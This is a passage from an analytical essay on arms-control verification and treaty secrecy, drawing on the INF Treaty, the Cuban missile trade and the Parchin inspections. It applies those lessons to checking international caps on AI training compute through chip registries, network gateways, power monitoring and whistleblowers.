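The Soviet Union's behaviour between 1988 and 1991 is some of the best evidence that verification matters. The same government that destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors was also running an illegal biological programme that nobody could inspect. A general wish to cheat, or to comply, can't explain both. The comparison isn't perfect, because missiles are much easier to count than laboratory cultures, and because Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty but had inherited the biological programme from people who, according to Leitenberg, regularly lied to him.

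Weak verification explains less about why the agreements with Germany and Japan failed. Both governments wanted to overturn the existing order, and by the end neither was trying to hide it. Perfect inspections would have documented their rearmament without removing the reasons for it. The United States likewise wanted a different treaty from New START, and probably would have even with inspectors in every Russian missile base.

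Poor relations can also cause both weak checks and failure, which makes the two seem more closely connected than they are. The allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany partly because they were losing the will to enforce the treaty. Russia closed its sites during a war in which the United States was arming its enemy. The checks ended before the treaties failed, so anyone who looked only at the order of events might conclude that losing the checks caused the failure.

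The historical record may also be biased in the opposite direction, understating how badly a weakly verified limit on a decisive technology would fail. States often agree to weak checks when they think a violation would do little harm. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it doubted they were militarily useful, so it could accept a ban without inspections more easily than it could for missiles. Treaties on the most dangerous weapons either included stronger checks or were never agreed.

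Verification may affect how a dissatisfied party escapes an agreement more than whether it stays. Japan gave notice that it was withdrawing because it could not build a fleet of battleships in secret, while the Soviet Union could hide its work on biological weapons, so it signed the treaty and kept making them. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements while the United States has withdrawn from them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although he says that Russia and Iran were complying. One reason he gives for the difference is that a state without a free press or opposition parties is less likely to be exposed when it cheats.

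The other parties are usually much better off when a party leaves an agreement openly than when it cheats secretly. Japan's rivals had two years to prepare, while NATO had no warning of the Soviet biological programme. Good checks can therefore be useful even when they don't save the agreement, because they make a party that wants to leave more likely to give notice.

### What a violation does to a treaty

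Some critics think verification is a distraction from a deeper problem. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order, whereas Russia and China want to replace it. In his view, they would use any treaty to gain an advantage, so greater transparency would not persuade them to cooperate. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed. For example, the United States could easily sign a treaty with Britain but has no reason to. Trachtenberg still favours talking to Russia and China, as long as nobody expects a deal.

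Gray's argument fits Germany in 1935 and Japan in 1934 well. It fits the INF Treaty badly, because two hostile governments negotiated it and then destroyed thousands of missiles. A defender could reply that relations were already improving by 1987, so the treaty was no longer needed. But if every successful treaty is counted as unnecessary, no evidence could count against the theory.

Parties also don't need to share a goal to benefit from the same limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the Nixon administration pursued several aims with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, including American advantage. The treaty limited defences against missiles, so the large build-up of Soviet offensive missiles that followed did not by itself violate it. Trachtenberg nonetheless treats the treaty as a failure because of that build-up.

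In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue that states can reach a new agreement before settling disputes about cheating on earlier ones. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It also violated SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Many Americans wanted to resolve these disputes before signing another agreement. The two countries negotiated the INF Treaty anyway, and the Soviet Union didn't deal with the earlier violations until 1989.

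Egel and Vaynman say that neither violation brought down the agreement it broke. This is true of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which lasted until the United States left for other reasons, but it understates the damage to SALT II. The Senate never ratified SALT II, and President Ronald Reagan cited Soviet violations in 1986 when he announced that the United States would no longer follow its limits.

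Their other examples concern treaties with many members. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them, nor did North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty lead many others to seek nuclear weapons. Most members had their own reasons to stay, and one small state's behaviour did not change those reasons. A treaty between two rivals may be less resilient, because a single violator is half the membership.

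An agreement can also remain a useful source of information after a member violates it. The Open Skies Treaty allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 after complaining about Russian violations. Egel and Vaynman point out that the United States lost images it could share without revealing its spy satellites, and that such images had helped it respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014.

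They recommend that treaties include responses short of withdrawal, such as sanctions that end when the violator returns to compliance. Otherwise the main punishment for cheating is to end the agreement, which may be what the violator wants. Many treaties also have a joint commission where the parties can raise complaints in private. These commissions can clear up misunderstandings, but only if both sides want an answer. The INF Treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the Russian missile, and Russia continued to deny that it had broken the treaty.

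## When does confidentiality help an agreement?

The joint commissions that hear complaints about arms treaties work in private because a government can correct a mistake more easily if it doesn't have to admit it to its rivals and its own public. These commissions hide only their discussions, but governments also hide promises, sometimes for good reasons.

### Why honest parties keep secrets

According to Deeks (2017), in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements*, the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year and probably many more that are only politically binding. The ones that have become public deal mostly with intelligence, military cooperation and weapons.

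Deeks, a law professor, gives five reasons why states hide such agreements. Publishing an agreement may defeat its purpose if, say, a promise to share intelligence reveals how one side collects it. Secrecy can make negotiators more open with each other, for example about how many nuclear weapons they have. A partner may want to avoid looking weak or seeming to give up some of its sovereignty. Deeks worries more about the last two reasons. A government may expect its public to oppose the deal, or it may doubt that the deal is legal.

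Most of the agreements Deeks could examine fitted the purposes of the UN Charter, such as self-defence or avoiding armed conflict. She accepts that the ones still hidden may be worse. Governments try hardest to protect their most embarrassing secrets, but officials are also more likely to leak a deal that shocks them, so the known agreements could be better or worse than the rest. She also suggests that a government might avoid an illegal deal because its partner could reveal it.

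Confidentiality can also make inspections acceptable. Coe and Vaynman suggest using an inspector that reports only whether a state complies. This could make a deal possible in the earlier example, where a state refused access because its rival would learn too much. If the rival could then gain only 6 from a conflict instead of 7, the inspected state could offer it 6.2, and both would prefer the deal. Engineers hope to build similar checks for AI data centres that confirm compliance without exposing a developer's models.

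However, secrecy makes it harder for a well-meaning state to reassure others. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) starts from the premise that a government hiding hostile plans must limit who can discuss them, which tends to make the plans worse. If a government works openly enough that outsiders would probably notice hostile plans, seeing none gives them some reassurance, which they can't get from a state that hides most of its dealings.

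Deeks defends secret agreements only with qualifications, pointing to existing checks within the American system and proposing procedural protections that any state could adopt to reduce the harm to democracy. These could include showing the text to a few legislators in confidence or setting a date for its release. President John F. Kennedy did neither when he secretly promised the Soviet Union in 1962 that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

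### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked the United States to remove its own Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return. Many of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade because the United States would appear to be abandoning a NATO ally under pressure.

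That evening, Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report, published in translation by the National Security Archive, the open part of the offer was that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States would lift the blockade and promise not to invade. Robert Kennedy added privately that the United States would also withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey. He said this would take at least four or five months and that the president could not discuss it publicly because doing so would tear NATO apart. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later recalled that any Soviet mention of the promise was supposed to cancel it.

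Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. He also sent a private letter confirming the trade, but Robert Kennedy gave it back. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States would keep its oral promise, but that such a letter could ruin his political career if it came out.

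*The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Burr and Nuti, recounts that only nine American officials knew about the promise. They did not include Vice President Lyndon Johnson or Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, who had been the first to suggest a trade. Kennedy did not tell Turkey or Italy, which both had Jupiters. When Italy's prime minister asked Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, whether they had made a deal, both denied it. McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, also denied it to Congress.

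The Soviet Union hid the trade from its allies too. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader that he had dropped the demand about Turkey. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, found out in 1963 when Khrushchev accidentally read him a document that mentioned the trade. Castro concluded that the Soviet Union had used Cuba as a bargaining chip.

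The United States kept its promise. It began dismantling the missiles in Turkey on 15 April 1963 and removed the last one on 24 April, just under six months after the meeting. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Turkey's generals were reluctant to lose the missiles, so the United States reversed planned cuts in military aid, promised early delivery of fighter-bombers and sent a submarine armed with newer Polaris missiles to visit a Turkish port. It also removed the Italian Jupiters, partly to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous.

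This deal had no written text and no inspectors, but it was easy to check. The Jupiters were large missiles that stood in the open, and Turkey's foreign minister announced in January 1963 that they would be removed. The Soviet Union had to watch for only one visible action with a rough deadline. The United States could watch the missiles leave Cuba from aircraft and ships, although Castro refused to admit UN inspectors. A secret promise to limit something invisible, such as laboratory research, would have been much harder to trust.

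It is less clear that the deal had to be secret. Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the UN secretary-general to propose the same trade in public if the private offer failed. If Kennedy would have used it, secrecy made the concession less politically damaging for him but was not the only way to avoid a war.

### What the Cuban secret cost

The secret harmed Stevenson almost at once. In a December 1962 magazine article, two friends of President Kennedy accused Stevenson of wanting to appease the Soviet Union by trading missile bases. *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (Kornbluh, 2022) cites evidence that Kennedy had edited the draft and left the accusation in.

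The secrecy also led US officials to misunderstand why they had succeeded. About two weeks after the crisis, Pentagon officials who knew nothing of the trade wrote a study of the crisis, which concluded that the Soviet Union had backed down because the United States had threatened serious military action. Bundy and others kept the secret until the late 1980s, so most scholars and officials worked from an incomplete account for a generation.

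Kornbluh argues that this encouraged American leaders to rely on force. Leslie Gelb, a foreign policy analyst, made a similar argument to the Council on Foreign Relations. Sestanovich (2012) disputes Gelb's reading in *Of Myths and Missiles*. According to USIP's summary, the historian Eliot Cohen thought that overconfidence among Kennedy's and Johnson's aides after the crisis helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War.

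However, Vietnam is weak evidence against keeping the trade secret. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy all knew about it, and all three still advised Johnson to escalate the war in 1965. Johnson might have learned something from the full story, but the advisers who knew it did not become more willing to compromise.

The alliance suffered less damage than Kennedy had feared, although many people guessed the truth. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found in January 1963 that almost every Italian leader he met believed there had been a deal. İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of the deal in 1963. Turkey stayed in NATO. A public trade in October 1962 might have done more harm, because Turkey would have lost its missiles before anyone had offered a replacement.

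### Inspecting Parchin

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. On the same day Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, published a timetable for settling old questions about possible weapons work. The timetable mentioned two separate arrangements, one about a military site at Parchin, near Tehran, but the IAEA didn't publish the text of either.

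Western intelligence suggested that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in a building at Parchin more than a decade earlier. Iran called this intelligence fabricated, according to Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*. The IAEA (2015) reported that satellite images since February 2012 had shown activity at the site that had probably made effective verification harder. Routine inspections did not cover Parchin because it was not a nuclear facility. SIPRI's *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016) explains that the agency could still ask for managed access.

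Inspectors often look for traces of uranium by wiping surfaces and analysing the dust. IAEA staff usually take these samples themselves, but at Parchin Iranian technicians took them. The Associated Press had revealed the plan in August from a leaked draft (CBS News, *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*). The IAEA monitored the technicians with video, still cameras and GPS tracking (Erdbrink and Sanger, 2015, *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*). Its director general, Yukiya Amano, then made the agency's first visit to the building on 20 September and found signs of recent renovation.

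Because the text was confidential, people disagreed about whether inspectors had to be present. Diplomats familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that they would be (*Experts urge release of details of IAEA inspection at Iran site*), but an Iranian spokesman said afterwards that they had not been (Los Angeles Times, *UN agency*, 2015). The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* also describes sampling that inspectors directed without being there in person. SIPRI considered sampling by Iranians unusual but technically sound if inspectors were there to watch. That defence was less convincing if they watched through a camera, because someone in the room can more easily notice fresh paint and ask for a sample from behind it.

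In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, Amano (2015) replied to critics that he had a legal duty to keep the arrangements confidential, as he did with hundreds of others, and that they did not lower the agency's standards. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, knew of no other case where a state suspected of weapons work had been allowed to have its own staff take the samples. Both men could be right, because routine confidentiality can cover an unusual procedure.

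The US Congress had passed a law in May 2015 requiring the president to submit the whole nuclear deal, including side agreements, for review. President Barack Obama's administration said it could not hand over the two IAEA texts because it did not have them. Officials described the contents to members of Congress in closed briefings, and Amano met senators in August but would not show them the documents. In September the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that the president had not complied with the law. Opponents could not get enough votes in the Senate to block the deal, so it went ahead.

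The IAEA reported on 2 December that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. At Parchin, the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency therefore did not simply accept Iran's account, but it could not establish what had happened. The earlier building work may have contributed more to that uncertainty than the sampling did. The agency's board closed the investigation two weeks after the report.

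Confidentiality probably helped the IAEA get into a building that Iran had kept closed to it for years, but it covered more than it needed to. Iran had an obvious reason to hide the layout of a military base, but publishing who would take the samples would have done it little harm beyond some embarrassment. The secrecy also made the deal easier for opponents to attack. When President Donald Trump left the deal in 2018, he complained about access to military sites, but also about expiry dates and Iran's missiles, which no disclosure about Parchin would have changed.

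### Evidence that nobody can publish

The governments that suspected Iran of weapons tests at Parchin could not safely publish everything they knew. A state that proves another is cheating may reveal the informant or satellite that found the evidence, but if it stays silent, the cheating continues. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies this choice in nuclear cases.

In the earlier worked example, a deal needed a 16 per cent chance of detection each quarter. Suppose an informant raises the watching state's chance of detection from 5 to 30 per cent. Publishing the informant's report might stop one violation, but the chance would fall back to 5 per cent, which is too low to deter the next one. The United States faced a similar problem when it accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF Treaty. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and Russia used the lack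 of detail to dismiss the accusation.

An international agency can make this choice easier. A state can show it the evidence in confidence, and the agency can then ask for an inspection, compare the evidence with other information and announce its own conclusion. Other governments get an independent judgement without learning who the informant was. Carnegie and Carson found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained new inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from confidentiality.

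This solution gives more influence to states with good intelligence services. These states can decide which suspicions reach the agency and hold back evidence against their friends. The accused state may also have to answer claims without seeing the evidence behind them, as Iran complained. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) calls such sharing risky for both intelligence services and inspectors, but critical to effective verification. The CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq shows one of the risks, and an agency that accepts secrets from its members must therefore not collect intelligence for them.

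Publicity can also do harm when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations often weakens the rules, because states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the cheater. In the example of the three developers, if C discovered that A had slightly exceeded the cap, a private warning might bring A back under it, while a public accusation might persuade other companies that nobody takes the cap seriously. But routine private warnings would let A cheat repeatedly without outsiders noticing.

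### What governments must publish

After the First World War, the League of Nations tried to abolish secret treaties. Under its founding covenant, no treaty was binding until the League had registered it. Article 102 of the UN Charter also requires registration, but the only penalty for not registering a treaty is that a party cannot rely on it before a UN body, such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice.

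The International Court of Justice confirmed in Qatar v. Bahrain (1994) that an unregistered treaty is still binding. Azaria (2017), in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States*, adds that secret agreements can help to interpret public ones. Under the UN Charter, the penalty for not registering a treaty is that the parties can't invoke it before UN organs. This rarely matters to governments that have hidden a treaty, since they are unlikely to want to argue about it in public.

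Secrecy can still make such agreements hard to enforce. In 2013 and 2014, Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours that it would limit its support for groups hostile to them. Deeks suggests that Qatar's failure to comply may have contributed to their 2017 quarrel. Outsiders could not check the accusations against the text of the agreements until somebody leaked it that summer.

American law goes further than the Charter. Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after learning that presidents had made secret military commitments abroad. The Act gave the government 60 days to send Congress the text of any international agreement other than a treaty, which the Senate would see anyway. If publication would harm national security, the text went only to the foreign affairs committees, in confidence. Later amendments required officials to write down oral agreements, so a president who repeated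 Kennedy's promise today would probably have to put it in writing and show it to the committees.

Congress strengthened the act again in 2022. The State Department must now send Congress the texts every month and publish most of them within 120 days, although classified material can stay secret. The act also covers non-binding arrangements with foreign governments or organisations if they are likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy. But it exempts non-binding arrangements made under defence or intelligence authorities, which probably include many of the secret ones. Nor would the act have given Congress access to the Parchin text, because the United States was not a party to it.

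Many agreements do not have to be registered as treaties. Article 102 does not apply to political promises that the parties do not intend to be legally binding, so two governments can avoid it by calling their deal a memorandum of understanding and wording it as non-binding. Contracts with companies do not count as treaties either. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that an oil concession between Iran's government and a British company was only a contract, despite its great diplomatic importance. Stock market rules may require a listed company to disclose an important contract, but they usually let it black out sensitive terms. If A, B and C are all private companies, they may not have to publish the cap or the letter.

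### Telling protective secrets from harmful ones

Since the law leaves so much unpublished, the parties need another way to decide which secrets are safe. A useful test is whether the hidden term makes another party wrong about what it has been promised. The shielded rooms in a managed inspection are safe by this test, because everyone knows that the treaty allows some shielding and can take it into account. The private letter between A and B is not, because C still believes that the cap binds A and B too.

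Treaty law has a similar rule. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two members of a larger treaty can change it between themselves only if, among other conditions, they leave the other members' rights intact, and they must normally notify the others first. If A, B and C were states, the letter would break both rules.

The Jupiter promise passes the test between the United States and the Soviet Union, because both knew what they had agreed. It does less well for Turkey, which had reason to expect that its ally would ask before trading away the missiles based there. The United States sought Turkey's consent and replaced the missiles, but only after promising the Soviet Union that they would be removed. A secret that protects an agreement with an enemy can therefore weaken an agreement with an ally. Secret alliances often had this problem. Germany, for example, promised Russia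 neutrality without telling its ally Austria-Hungary.

In Iran's case, the result depends on who counts as a party. The American government knew roughly what the IAEA had arranged and accepted it. Members of Congress were not parties to the nuclear deal, but they had to decide whether to block it. The administration had assured them that inspections would be thorough. Anyone who took this assurance to mean that inspectors themselves would collect the samples at Parchin had misunderstood, and the confidential text made the mistake harder to correct.

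A term can pass the test and still be undemocratic, as Japan's secret arrangements for American nuclear weapons were. The test also does not catch secrets about the parties' strength. If A and B secretly share their chips but stay under the cap, C still gets what they promised. But C does not know how quickly they could break out of the agreement, and might have insisted on closer monitoring if it had. For terms like this, it is better to ask whether C would have wanted a different agreement if it had known about them.

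C cannot answer either question without seeing the hidden term. A and B can, but they benefit from deciding that their letter is harmless. Someone else therefore has to read the letter alongside the public agreement. This could be a legislative committee if the parties are states, or an auditor all three trust if they are companies.

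## What can be checked about AI development?

An auditor who has read both the cap and the private letter knows what A, B and C have promised, but not how they are using their chips. How hard that is to find out depends partly on the technology.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies, nearly all with civilian uses, to explain why states have limited some and not others. They argue that if a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If armed forces and industry also use the technology everywhere, they add, close access reveals many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

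A uranium enrichment plant can supply either a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and a visit reveals little about a country's army or its other industries. This helps explain why so many states accept nuclear inspections. Satellites are a harder case because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both superpowers' armed forces and many businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they expect military AI to fall into it. They suggest that states regulate what others do with such technology instead of who has it, although a violation would then be discovered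 only after the damage was done.

### Chips and models

Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so applying their argument to AI chips goes beyond their evidence. A chip looks the same whatever it is computing, and many industries use AI. But chips are easier to track than satellites or software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could keep track of chips, as they can with uranium, but would struggle to tell what the chips are for.

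Models are harder to control because they are files that anyone with access can copy, and the same weights can help a company write software or help an army plan a cyberattack. An inspector would need access to a developer's most closely guarded secrets to see how its model works.

A training cap avoids part of this problem because it applies to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors need to know only how much compute went into a model, not what the model is for. They still have to distinguish a large training run from permitted work such as inference (running a finished model to answer requests), which uses the same basic arithmetic.

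States can sometimes make a technology easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets on their pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

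Scher and Thiergart suggest measures that could do the same for AI. States could build AI data centres away from military bases and other computers, so that an inspection would reveal less. Data centres could also group their chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. A pod could still handle text requests, but it could not exchange data quickly enough to take part in a large training run. These limits might make image and video work impractical. They could also become ineffective if new training methods need less communication.

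### The main checks

Two sources, Scher and Thiergart and the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe most of the checks researchers have proposed. The preparation times below are mostly Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates from late 2024, which assume strong political support.

| Check | What it observes | What else it may reveal | Preparation time | What it cannot observe |
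|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Each owner's total computing power | Under 1 year | What the chips compute; unregistered chips |
| Site inspection | Which chips are at a declared site | The building's layout and security | Under 1 year | The work itself, unless inspectors can read the code; undeclared sites |
| Devices on or beside chips | Location, memory contents or code | Models and data, if the device is insecure | 2–5 years | Chips without a device |
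| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Models and data, if the tap is insecure | Still in design | Work that sends nothing through the tap |
| Compute accounting | Whether verified work explains the chips' total use | How busy the chips are | Under 1 year, but needs other checks | Runs smaller than the margin of error |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Code and data, if the test site is insecure | 1–5 years | Undeclared work |
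| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Unrelated company or state secrets | Under 1 year | Projects whose staff all stay silent |
| Satellites and other national technical means | Large sites, cooling equipment and power supply | Other activity nearby | Under 1 year | Small sites; what the chips compute |

The checks that states could introduce soonest mostly show where chips are. Without new technology, inspectors would have to read the code to learn what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart say that such access can make up for immature technology, but a developer would find it the hardest kind of access to accept.

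### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so monitors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. For chips already in use, Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which has named the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

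A registry can cover nearly all the world's chips and still miss enough for a large violation. In the running example, where each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would be only 5 per cent of the total but would reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. Identifying a chip's owner is also easier than finding the chip. Epoch AI had located buildings housing only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

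Satellite images can help find big data centres by showing their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-type chips. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The estimate comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. The study's software found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones.

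A site with 10,000 chips would need about 230 days to reach the cap. So if nobody hides their sites, satellites could find most of those that could exceed the cap within a few months. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a determined state might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can compare a random sample of its chips with the registry and install cameras to check that nobody adds or removes any. If they need complete certainty that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, they can have the owner switch off the power, but this also stops permitted work.

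### Devices on chips and cables

A chip could help prove its location by replying to servers around the world, which would use the delay to estimate how far away it is. It would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect this key from a powerful state with physical access to them. More secure chips would take at least two years to develop, and replacing a large share of the chips now in use would take at least another year.

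A quicker option is to put a small monitoring processor beside each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another for production and installation. The monitored state might suspect that the device is a spying tool, and the inspecting state might suspect that its rival tampered with the device in the factory.

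Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, present a design that tries to avoid this suspicion. It works as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving a data centre passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the contents.
3. The inspector receives only the hashes. An optical splitter lets the operator watch that cable and confirm that nothing else is going through it.
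4. The operator stores the original data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
5. The facility checks the data against the hashes and the declared work, without showing the data to the inspector.

An inspector can check a random sample instead of every record. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are. If one in a hundred is false, a sample of about 320 gives the same chance.

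This check would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's case for putting AI in the dead zone, because an inspector could check a developer's compliance without seeing its code. But Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification, not a working device. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a hidden training run out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly detect the run. The parties would also need a secure facility for the checks and guards to prevent other connections to the building.

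### Accounting for the work

Compute accounting starts with the maximum amount of computation a data centre's chips could have done in a given period. Inspectors subtract the work they have verified, then check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation.

If A has 60,000 chips, they can do about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day quarter. If inspectors verify 70 per cent of this, the unverified 7 × 10²⁵ is below the cap. But over two such quarters the unverified amount reaches 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is enough for a six-month run that exceeds the cap. To keep the unverified amount below the cap for a whole year, inspectors must verify at least 89 per cent of A's capacity, and a larger share if A has more chips.

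The figures may not match even when A is honest. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors need to know how much extra computation is normal before they can treat a gap as suspicious.

Inspectors can verify declared work by re-running parts of it. The developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. The inspectors would choose a few short stretches and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether training from each saved copy produces the next. Re-running can confirm almost anything about a declared run, including the data and the model's design, but the two sides first have to build a data centre that neither can spy on.

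Power meters provide a separate clue about how hard the chips are working. Because a determined state could probably disguise its power use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector with access to the code first watch some approved work and record its power pattern. The inspector would need to see the code again only if later readings differed from that pattern.

Scher and Thiergart note that earlier studies had some success in identifying chips' work from such measurements. Several papers from 2026 examine what the measurements can reveal when the owner might be hiding something. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine five-second power recordings from Nvidia's H200 chip and 680 designed to mislead the classifier. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes recordings in which the chip was training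 a model while supposedly only serving one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a single meter for a whole facility, which mixes together the power used by different jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computing a given power reading could conceal. These papers rely on laboratory recordings and mathematical models, and a data centre with an uncooperative owner would be a much harder test.

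### What employees might report

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. Suppose 200 employees know about a training run that exceeds the agreed cap, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 employees know.

The real chance could be far lower, because those running a secret programme can choose employees they trust and threaten them. The Soviet biological weapons programme had dozens of sites, yet Western governments waited more than fourteen years for a senior defector. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and ways to report that work even under heavy surveillance. International inspectors could also interview employees on neutral ground. These measures need little new technology, but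 nobody can predict how well they would work in a particular country.

### How the checks support one another

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it was allowed, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. A careful cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 90 per cent of violations at known sites but only 5 per cent at hidden ones, the cheat will use a hidden site and face a 5 per cent chance of being caught, well below the 16 per cent a quarter needed in the earlier worked example.

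The paper therefore proposes six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each would contribute to all four tasks. If three independent layers each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 78 per cent chance. The layers also fail for different reasons, so an engineer could still report a violation that a flawed chip had missed, and a power meter would still give a reading if the engineer stayed silent.

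However, the layers are not completely independent. Taps and meters only work at sites where someone has installed them, so finding hidden sites depends mainly on chip records, employees and intelligence. Re-running work and analysing sensor data may both require the same trusted facility, and a flaw there would weaken both. The six layers are also meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller violation could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

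The authors interviewed 18 experts and think states could eventually be confident in the full verification system, but expect that states could get around its technical layers until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, reaches a similar conclusion. It classes site inspections and power monitoring as ready to use, and compute meters inside chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches as still in development. An agreement signed now would have to rely mostly on inspectors, employees and intelligence agencies.

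### A fixed cap when training becomes more efficient

Even a perfectly enforced compute threshold would become less restrictive as developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute. Published estimates of this improvement range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how each rate would affect the 10²⁶ cap after two years. The last column uses the earlier example, in which 20,000 chips reach the cap in 116 days.

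| Efficiency gain each year | Compute once needed to match a run at the cap | Compute needed to match today's run at the cap | Chips needed to do this in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 560 |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 78 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² | 6 |

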